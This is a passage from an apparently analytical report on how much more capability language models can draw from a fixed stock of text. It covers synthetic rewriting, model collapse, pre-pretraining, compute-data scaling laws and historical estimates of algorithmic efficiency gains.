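Most large-scale rewriting is done by a finished model. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) lists several releases that use synthetic text to improve data quality or make up for a shortage of data, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, the open model Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset.

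*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewritten dataset from the data company DatologyAI. Models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points higher when trained on it than on Nemotron-Synth, another synthetic dataset. The comparison shows that some ways of rewriting work better than others, but doesn't measure how much more the original text could yield. Yang and colleagues cite DatologyAI's work as evidence that text from a teacher model can be seven times as effective as real data, but add that the student model's improvement soon levels off near the teacher's ability.

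Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment at the same small scale as their earlier work on weight decay and ensembles. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, rewrite 200 million tokens of web text in the style of Wikipedia. With 32 rewrites of every document, a 300-million-parameter model's loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much original text. The rewrites totalled about 3.7 billion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as the original, and the gain had almost levelled off by that point.

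They raised the saving to 1.64 times by joining all the rewrites of a document, followed by the original, into one "megadocument". Putting the original last worked better than putting it first, perhaps because predicting a detailed text from a looser version of it teaches the model more than the reverse. Another version, which inserted passages explaining how each part of a document led to the next, reached 1.80 times. Both kinds of megadocument let the model train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted.

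These savings add to those from ensembles. Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging an unlimited number of models would give a loss of 3.31 without rewritten training text, and at least 0.12 lower with it. Training each model on another model's unprompted output didn't lower the 3.31 limit, which suggests that this self-distillation and averaging draw on the same source of improvement.

A strict test of the claim would count the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama, far more than the 200 million in the experiment. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that the student isn't only absorbing Llama's knowledge. A student five times larger gained more from the rewrites, although it had less to learn from the same teacher. In earlier work that they cite, Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

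*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. For most rewriting instructions, using a model with more than a billion parameters brought almost no further benefit. The choice of instructions mattered more, and structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrase. If rewriting is fairly simple, a model trained only on the corpus could learn to do it once the corpus is large enough. Kim and colleagues couldn't test this directly because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow instructions.

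The largest savings come from Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They used reinforcement learning to train an existing one-billion-parameter model as a rewriter, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model in training. Whenever the model in training stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter and produced a new batch. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio implies. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition.

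The savings are far larger when measured against the original text. With 4 billion unique tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model matched the average score expected from 74 billion fresh ones, an 18-fold saving. Repetition alone accounted for a 5.5-fold saving. For the 400-million-parameter model, the total saving was about 43-fold. Since effective compute grows with the square of the saving in text, these results seem to support the claim.

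There are good reasons to discount them. The models were small and their size was fixed, so even fresh text soon stopped helping much. Increasing the fresh text from 13 billion to 48 billion tokens raised the 400-million-parameter model's average score by less than three points, so a small gain in score converts into a very large amount of text. The square rule also doesn't apply to such over-trained models.

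The method may also prepare models for the particular tests used to evaluate them. It turns documents into questions and answers, among other formats, and measures their usefulness with a separate collection of instruction tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten text beat the one trained on fresh text by more than five points on commonsense questions but scored 2.6 points lower at choosing how a passage continues. If rewritten text were a full substitute for fresh text, the two models should have done equally well on both tests.

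Facts that the writing model added from outside the source text probably don't explain most of the gain. When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, which left the model freer to add its own material, the multiple over repeating the source text fell from 5.2 to 2.1. Still, the writing model and the models that scored its output all learned their skills from other text.

### Model collapse and the original text

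Training on model output can also make models worse. Yu and Xiong cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse. When models train on synthetic text over successive generations, their output loses the rare parts of the original distribution and becomes more uniform.

Chance alone can remove rare facts from generated training data. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned the right probabilities writes a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If the next model trains only on those documents, the fact will be missing from its training data and from that of its successors. Real models lose rare facts faster when they favour typical text over unusual text.

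One round of training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily harm a model. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes training small models on text they had generated without any prompt. One model with half a billion parameters improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, but training it the same way on a general collection of pre-training text didn't have that effect. The gains were temporary and depended on the model. Collapse becomes likely when synthetic text replaces the original over many rounds and nobody checks the output.

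A short calculation shows why keeping the original text helps so much. Let p(d) be the probability of a document d in real text and q(d) its probability in synthetic text. If a share s of the training documents is synthetic, a model that learns the mixture perfectly assigns d the probability:

m(d) = (1 − s) × p(d) + s × q(d)

This is never less than (1 − s) × p(d), so the synthetic text can raise the loss on a real document by at most −ln(1 − s). If three quarters of the documents are synthetic, that is 1.39 nats for the whole document, or about 0.001 nats per token in Kim and colleagues' corpus, where the average document has 1,243 tokens. The increase is small because the model can soon identify which kind of document it is processing and adjust its predictions. The bound disappears if all the documents are synthetic. With real models, the increase can also exceed the bound, because they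 use some of their limited capacity to learn the peculiarities of synthetic text.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that mixtures of synthetic and ordinary web text outperformed web text alone at every synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent, with the best results between 60 and 80 percent. The original web text remained essential for commonsense reasoning and variety of language. Yang and colleagues used a smaller share of synthetic text than these best mixtures, with real text making up 62.5 to 87.5 percent of the training tokens.

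Yu and Xiong looked for early signs of collapse by sorting 500 documents into eight groups by meaning. After rewriting, 99 percent stayed in the same group, compared with 42 percent when the rewriting model had no special training. The rewritten text was still somewhat more predictable than real text. Keeping earlier batches also helped, as the 400-million-parameter model closed 79 percent of the gap in scores between repetition and fresh text with all the batches and 57 percent with only the latest. The experiment doesn't test long chains of models learning from one another, because the method converged after three rounds and every rewrite started from an original document.

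### Training on artificial sequences first

Some researchers instead use simple programs to generate training data that contains no human language. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on this data before it trains on any text. They hope the model will learn general skills, such as inferring a rule or keeping track of something mentioned much earlier, and then need less text to learn language. The programs could generate unlimited data without relying on another model's knowledge.

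*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates training data from a grid of coloured cells that changes step by step. A small neural network with random parameters sets the rule for how each cell's new colour depends on the cells around it. The rule differs between sequences, so the language model has to infer it from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. A first training stage on 164 million tokens of this data made models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters up to 6 percent better at predicting text and helped them learn up to 1.6 times faster. It worked better than a first stage on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

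In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments on cellular automata and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. They then changed the random starting values in the table that represents each token, reducing their standard deviation from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9 percent, and the advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared. Much of the reported gain had come from comparing the method with a poorly initialised model.

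They then held total compute equal, so compute used for artificial data left less for text. They tested cellular automata, nested brackets and an artificial language in which the model has to recall the values of names. None of these made models better at predicting unseen text than ordinary text did, whether text was scarce or plentiful. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from cellular automata or brackets, the two methods they tried on it. A few test scores rose at the smallest compute budget, but starting with ordinary text from another source raised them by about as much.

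The comparison with scarce text tested only mild scarcity. It limited training to 100 million unique tokens and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the best models had 561 to 708 million parameters. At those sizes, the compute covers only about three epochs, and repeating text that few times works almost as well as using fresh text. So the experiment doesn't show whether artificial data would help a developer who has already repeated the text until it stops helping.

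Stern and colleagues did find one gain when they added artificial data without taking any compute away from text. It helped a 336-million-parameter model that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text to learn from. At a billion tokens, the gain disappeared when the model used the best starting values. A developer with trillions of tokens would therefore have little reason to expect a gain, although none of the models in the study had more than a billion parameters.

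Stern and colleagues suspect that models forget what the artificial data taught them. Once training switched to ordinary text, the models quickly became worse at predicting the artificial sequences. Mixing the same amount of artificial data into every batch prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

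## Whether small-scale gains hold at the size of frontier models

The main experiments on fixed text use 100 to 200 million unique tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, at least 165,000 times as many, so applying the small-scale savings to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Better training methods keep about the same advantage over ordinary repetition as the dataset grows from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Repetition itself may help less on larger datasets, though researchers disagree about that. Even if the best savings held at every scale, no developer could yet afford the compute to obtain them on a frontier training set.

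### The case for a constant saving

After their experiments with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion. At all four dataset sizes, they estimate that the standard recipe would need about twice as much text to match a single very large model with strong weight decay, and about five times as much to match an unlimited ensemble of such models.

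They then fitted a curve to each method's losses as the number of unique tokens, D, increased:

L = A/D^α + E

The exponents α came out between 0.23 and 0.24, and the limits E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two methods share the same α and E, the saving in text is the same at every scale:

saving = (A of the old method ÷ A of the new method)^(1/α)

For example, with an exponent of 0.235, the old method needs about five times as much text if its A is 1.47 times as large. Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect equal limits. If every method would predict as well as possible given unlimited text and compute, then E is the entropy of text for all of them.

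The curves are fitted to very few points. For the ensembles, the researchers fitted a curve with three constants to four limits, each of which already relies on two extrapolations. They advise readers to treat the limits as rough estimates.

Small errors in the fitted constants have a large effect on the predictions at 30 trillion tokens. With a shared limit of 1.93 and an exponent of 0.235, the ensemble's predicted loss there is only 0.035 nats below the standard recipe's. The fitted limits differ by up to 0.07 nats, enough to erase that advantage or triple it. If the limits are equal but one exponent is 0.23 and the other 0.24, the fivefold data saving becomes roughly threefold or ninefold, depending on which method has the higher exponent.

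The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Xu and colleagues fitted three formulas to Kim and colleagues' losses for single models and got limits of 2.32, 2.44 and 2.66. The same formulas gave 0.23, 0.31 and 2.11 on Xu and colleagues' own runs. The formula that best predicted their held-back losses at 400 million tokens was accurate to about 0.006, but its limit fell from 0.31 to almost zero when those runs were left out of the fit. A formula can therefore predict the loss at the next dataset size accurately and still give an unreliable estimate of the limit.

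Some of the methods work on a larger model that has already been trained, as in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment with Llama, though stronger weight decay didn't help there. Averaging the parameters of the eight further-trained models produced a single model that scored 41.3 on the mathematics tests, slightly above the ensemble's 40.6, and that takes no more computation to run than any one of the eight. Averaging models trained from scratch produced models that scored close to chance.

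### What the constant saving would cost

Kim and colleagues' best measured ensemble has five models, each with seven parameters per unique token and trained for about 16 epochs. With the same proportions and 30 trillion tokens, each model would have 210 trillion parameters:

5 × 6 × 210 trillion × 16 × 30 trillion ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is about 3,200 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra and about 150 times the largest run that Epoch AI thinks current techniques could complete efficiently in three months.

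Strong weight decay also needs a large compute budget before it helps. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 made models worse when they trained on their text only once. Its fitted law predicts that the higher setting starts to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with 250 million unique tokens, and at about 10¹⁹ FLOP with 500 million. Both budgets are well over a hundred times what a compute-optimal run on the same text would use. If that ratio held at 30 trillion tokens, strong weight decay would start to help at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. So a method can fail to help today's frontier runs just because those runs still have plenty of text for their compute.

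### Compute-Data scaling laws

The most direct evidence that gains shrink comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and added up to 120 billion "derived" tokens by repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. The experiments took more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips. Their Compute-Data scaling law extends the Chinchilla formula:

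L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

Here D counts only the fresh tokens, and D′ counts the derived ones. The token effectiveness function, η, is the average worth of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It is 1 if derived tokens are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. With r standing for D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra epochs, the function is:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

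R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

This formula modifies Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition formula, in which text is worth at most 1 + R* times its size. They treated R* as a constant. Letting it vary with the model and the dataset reduced the typical prediction error on held-out repetition runs from 2.8 to 2.0 percent of the loss.

The law divides training into three regimes according to what would lower the loss:

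- **Compute-bound:** more repeats or paraphrases of the same text would still help.
- **Data-bound:** derived tokens have reached their ceiling, so only fresh text would help.
- **Model-bound:** even unlimited fresh text would no longer help, so the model has to be larger.

The compute-bound regime narrows as models and datasets grow. In the fit, R* falls as model size and tokens per parameter increase (ρ and σ are negative), so each dataset can be stretched less. The data term also shrinks, which leaves less loss for any substitute to remove.

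A worked example shows how steep the decline is. For repetition, the natural logarithm of K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. A model with 30 million parameters and 600 million tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, so:

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln 30,000,000 ≈ 2.61

R* is therefore 13.6. Four epochs add three repeats, each worth 0.90 of a fresh pass, so the text is worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text. At the same ratio, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens has an R* of 0.16. Its three repeats together are worth a sixth of a fresh pass, and further epochs add nothing.

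| Worth of the text, relative to reading it once | 30 million parameters, 600 million tokens | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | 3.7 times | 3.1 times | 1.16 times |
| Unlimited epochs | 14.6 times | 5.0 times | 1.16 times |
| Unlimited paraphrases | 36 times | 1.7 times | 1.00 times |

By the same constants, unlimited repetition would lower the largest model's loss by 0.0014 nats. Making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.035 nats, so a developer with spare compute should enlarge the model first.

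### How far to trust the decline

The last column extrapolates to a model 2,500 times larger than any in the experiments and a dataset 1,000 times larger. If R* stays at its fitted value for the 600-million-parameter model and only σ varies across its 95 percent confidence interval, repetition would add 5 to 26 percent to the largest dataset. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, far more than the predicted gain at 30 trillion tokens.

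The small-scale figures may also be too high, which would exaggerate the decline. Qin and colleagues used batches of about 2 million tokens throughout, so one pass over their smallest dataset updated the model only about 14 times. Repeating that dataset may have helped mainly by giving the model more updates.

The decline for paraphrases may be due more to the model that wrote them than to rewriting in general. A single model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote all of them, in a handful of formats such as question lists and tables. In the megadocument experiments, by contrast, a larger student model gained more from rewritten text than a smaller one.

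The strongest challenge comes from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, who found that repeated tokens are worth more when a model has more text per parameter. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared every repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. They then looked for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

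R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D counts all training tokens, including repeats. The threshold is four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and rises to about ten epochs at 300. It barely depends on model size.

Chai and Xiong argue that Qin and colleagues' method of estimating η from a fitted formula is unreliable, because loss changes so little on large datasets that small errors matter. In one of their runs, a model that read 25 billion tokens twice reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for 50 billion fresh tokens. The second reading was therefore worth 0.85 of a reading of fresh tokens. But if the first loss were off by 0.002, this value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. The formula, like Muennighoff and colleagues' version, also can't represent harmful repetition, which occurred in many of Chai and Xiong's runs. But the method may not explain the whole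 disagreement, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and Chai and Xiong used none.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives some theoretical support for Chai and Xiong's side. It analyses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and proves that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. Language models are much more complicated, so the proof shows only that gains don't inevitably decline with scale.

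### Growing the model and the text together

Studies also reach opposite conclusions about larger models because they hold different things fixed. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for web text stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The second comparison is closer to how developers scale up models, and it suggests that repeating data remains useful as models grow.

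Part of that stability may be peculiar to small models, however. Chai and Xiong found that R epochs over U unique tokens raise the loss, compared with the same number of fresh tokens, by about:

0.02 × ((R − 1) × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte

In this formula, N includes the table of vectors that represent tokens. This table makes up more than half of the smallest model but only 7 percent of the largest. Unique text grew in proportion to the rest of the model, so the penalty halved as the models grew. According to the fitted exponents, the benefit of reading more text also halved, so the best number of epochs stayed the same.

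In still larger models the table is negligible, so the penalty would stop falling while the benefit kept shrinking. Extrapolating to 1.5 trillion parameters puts the best number of epochs below two, but this is for training without weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that strong weight decay cut its version of the penalty by about 70 percent, and a cut of that size would bring the best number of epochs back to roughly four.

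### Whether the main results conflict

Kim and colleagues found a constant data saving, and Qin and colleagues found a shrinking one. Both findings can be right, because Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a standard recipe that also repeats its text, while Qin and colleagues compared repeated text with fresh text. Even if repetition became less valuable for every method as datasets grew, a better method could still need only a fifth as much text as the standard recipe.

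The two papers also make different assumptions about compute. Kim and colleagues let the number and size of the models grow without limit, so model size never limits the result. Qin and colleagues tune the learning rate and weight decay, but their law describes a single model of a given size, which is eventually limited by its size however often it trains on the text. A frontier developer with only a few times the compute-optimal budget is closer to Qin and colleagues' case. Kim and colleagues' results show what might become possible with thousands of times more compute.

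### From lower loss to better test scores

Nearly all these savings are measured by loss, and most of the evidence suggests that lower loss brings better test scores. Qin and colleagues plotted their models' scores against their losses and found that the runs fell on roughly the same curve, regardless of model size or whether the text was repeated or paraphrased. The scores were accuracy on five language and reading tests. For harder tests in mathematics, trivia and programming, where models this small answer almost at random, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

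Kim and colleagues chose their best methods by loss before running any benchmarks, so they couldn't have picked methods that happened to suit the tests. Their ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models averaged 64.4 percent on three tests, compared with 60.7 percent for the best single model of that size. However, loss and test scores don't always improve together. As the researchers increased the number of epochs, test scores kept improving until about twice the number at which the loss began to rise.

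Small differences in loss predict task scores poorly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, one pair of models trained on 500 million tokens had perplexities of 20.4 and 19.3, but the model with the lower perplexity did slightly worse on average across 19 tasks. In another pair, strong weight decay slightly raised perplexity but improved task results. When strong weight decay lowered perplexity by a larger amount, from 18.2 to 16.6, task results improved too. Xu and colleagues' hidden-token method raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions by ten points, but its other changes in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to 2.2 points, mostly within the margin of error.

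At frontier scale, the predicted differences in loss are a few hundredths of a nat at most, about the size at which these small-scale comparisons become unreliable. The tests also measure something very different from a frontier model's skills. None of these experiments shows whether a saving measured by loss would carry over to long programming tasks or research mathematics.

### The largest experiments

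Even the largest of these studies use far less text than a frontier run. Chai and Xiong trained a 361-million-parameter model for two epochs on their biggest repeated dataset, which has about 54 billion unique tokens. Yang and colleagues' experiments with synthetic text used a 6-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens and up to 20 epochs. Both datasets are more than 500 times smaller than 30 trillion tokens.

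These larger studies don't test the methods behind the biggest savings from repetition, and Chai and Xiong measured only loss. The fivefold saving is based on ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, nearly 19,000 times fewer than 30 trillion.

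## What past efficiency gains say about the room left

Experiments on fixed text have been run far below frontier scale, but the record of past language models comes much closer to it. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given result falls several-fold a year. At that pace, a 100- to 1,000-fold gain would take only a few years. However, much of the past gain came from better text, or from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Better training on unchanged text has probably contributed only about 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, and we can't tell from any of these rates how much room is left.

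### How researchers measure past gains

One method adds a time trend to a scaling law. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues compared the losses of 231 language models with their size, training data and publication date. In simplified form, the approach fits this formula:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective, and their sum is the growth rate of effective compute. The study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, which people usually round to three.

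The rate h would be especially useful here because it measures data efficiency. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain in the fit came from data efficiency, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameters, and only the total gain was fairly stable.

The other method, which needs no such formula, is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at successive dates, and measure how fast that minimum fell. Few models reach any given level, so the results are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

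The time-trend method has a different weakness. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

### The newest estimates and the time they imply

In February 2026, Epoch AI collected the available estimates of efficiency gains. Most of their central values were between 3- and 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, covering all stages of training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

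*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives an even higher figure. One way of averaging its results produces the title's 60-fold yearly rate, though the author's overall guess was 20-fold. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that an earlier model had already reached. These estimates usually leave out the compute of any larger model that a small one learned from.

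At a constant rate of r-fold a year, a total gain of G takes ln G ÷ ln r years.

| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Basis | Time to gain 100 times | Time to gain 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

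Progress may have sped up since then. In 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of 13 of its models, measured on text from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Converting these losses into an efficiency rate would require knowing how much compute each model used. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI failing to scale up pre-training for two years, then solving the problem and applying the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the jump combines more compute with a backlog of improvements and needn't mark a lasting change in pace.

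Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect the effects of later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Why a past rate doesn't reveal a ceiling

A steady rate of improvement is compatible with almost any amount of remaining room. Suppose that efficiency follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts out as exponential growth and flattens as it nears a ceiling. If M is current efficiency and K is the ceiling, the growth rate at any moment is:

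r × (1 − M/K)

If efficiency initially grew threefold a year, it would still be growing 2.7-fold a year with a ceiling ten times above current practice, and 2.997-fold with a ceiling a thousand times above it. Existing estimates are too imprecise to distinguish these cases, because their published intervals span factors of ten or more.

Past efficiency gains were large, but developers already use most of the improvements behind them, so those improvements don't count toward the room left. How large future gains can be depends on where the past ones came from and whether those sources can supply more.

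### Falling prices measure something else

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the estimated compute for training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

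Part of this decline reflects business conditions. Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a performance level was new, but two years later the rate was only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Cheaper hardware also lowers prices without any change in how developers train models.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It estimated that algorithms accounted for about threefold a year, after restricting the comparison to open models, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices.

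Even that threefold rate applies to running models, so its resemblance to the 2024 training estimate is a coincidence. A developer can cut the price of an answer by over-training a smaller model, but this uses more text and may not save any training compute.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Taken literally, Epoch AI's best guess implies that methods improved a million-fold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of a similarly puzzling gain, the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that the threefold rate implies.

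They started with small transformers and removed newer components one at a time, such as activation functions, ways of encoding word order, and optimisers. Most of these components saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the usual type of language model before the transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

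Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared how models improve with compute. Suppose that, above the irreducible part, the old method's loss falls as C^(−p) and the new method's as C^(−q), where q is larger than p. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The new method's advantage therefore grows as:

C^(q/p − 1)

Transformers have this kind of advantage over LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and extrapolate a 352-fold gain for an early transformer at 2023 levels. Switching from an older scaling law, which set the amount of training text too low, to Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total comes from the move to transformers and the change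 in scaling law.

The extrapolation is long, since the models tested had at most 29 million parameters, and a modest change in the fitted LSTM exponent would alter the total considerably. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning. But the dependence on scale matters even if the exact figure is wrong, because measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. If developers only kept enlarging the same mixture-of-experts transformer, its measured efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

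Part of the historical rate therefore depends on growth in compute that a fixed stock of text may not support. If compute (C) grows about 4.1-fold a year while the advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent, the advantage rises as roughly C^0.35. Enlarging today's biggest run 29-fold, the limit implied by Epoch's estimate of the text stock, would raise the advantage over LSTMs another threefold, but this would add nothing to what ordinary scaling already predicts for transformers.

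Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this effect barely distorts the rates of progress that companies measure internally, because they probably compare methods every few months. In Davidson's made-up example, mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenfold increase in training compute would raise that saving by only about 30 percent. If companies do measure progress this way, their figures are a better guide to new inventions than a comparison with models from 2012.

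Scale dependence also makes large future gains possible. A new architecture with a better scaling exponent might show little benefit in small experiments, or even perform worse, and still save a great deal of compute at frontier scale. The transformer was such an invention, but a rare one, so a smooth yearly rate is a poor way to forecast the next.

### How much of the gain is better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a different explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which compares Alibaba's Qwen 3 with Meta's much older Llama 2. The two models have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen 3 performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to a larger training set that matches the tested skills much more closely. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics,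 code and exam-style questions.

Millidge proposed testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold (1.51-fold a year), and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Together they reduced it about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

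The 12-fold gain is weak evidence of how much more a fixed stock of text could yield. Most of the collections are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and the newer ones are better mainly because developers learned to select better text. Better selection helps a small training run, which can use only a fraction of the archive anyway. A developer who needs all the usable text gains less, since stricter filtering leaves fewer tokens and forces more repetition. Larger models may also benefit less because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

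Better data cannot explain all past efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured progress by loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and training on exam-style questions does little to improve predictions of ordinary text. Data that resembles a test raises scores on that test more than it lowers loss, so estimates of progress based on test scores can reasonably differ from those based on loss.

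In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also questions how much text quality matters. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on a sentence-completion test using fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had repeated a small dataset many times, and Karpathy used a larger one once. Allowing for this, Gundlach estimates that better text, at the same quantity, gave about a two- to fourfold saving. The rest of the gain came from using text more sensibly, which is closer to drawing more capability from existing data. But avoiding excessive repetition and training on enough tokens are now standard practice, so developers can't make the same gains again.

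### Separating the kinds of improvement

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that a single rate combines several kinds of improvement that shouldn't go together. Changes to the core learning method have, by Byrnes's estimate, brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 beyond the transformer itself. Byrnes treats other changes separately:

- **Longer inputs:** Newer forms of attention, the mechanism that lets a model connect distant parts of a text, use less memory. They make long documents practical to process, which a count of operations hardly captures.
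- **Faster software:** Better use of chips might speed up a crude early program 20-fold, but chips can't do useful work more than 100 percent of the time.
- **Better data:** Filtering, synthetic text and expert-written examples raise test scores without necessarily improving the learning method.
- **New kinds of training:** Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that a simple efficiency multiplier doesn't describe well.

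Only the core learning method clearly affects how much more a developer could get from unchanged text in pre-training. Longer inputs might help a model connect facts within a document, but Byrnes found no good estimate of their value. Faster software reduces the cost and time of training but doesn't change what the model learns from each token. Expert-written examples and reinforcement learning use information from outside the existing text.

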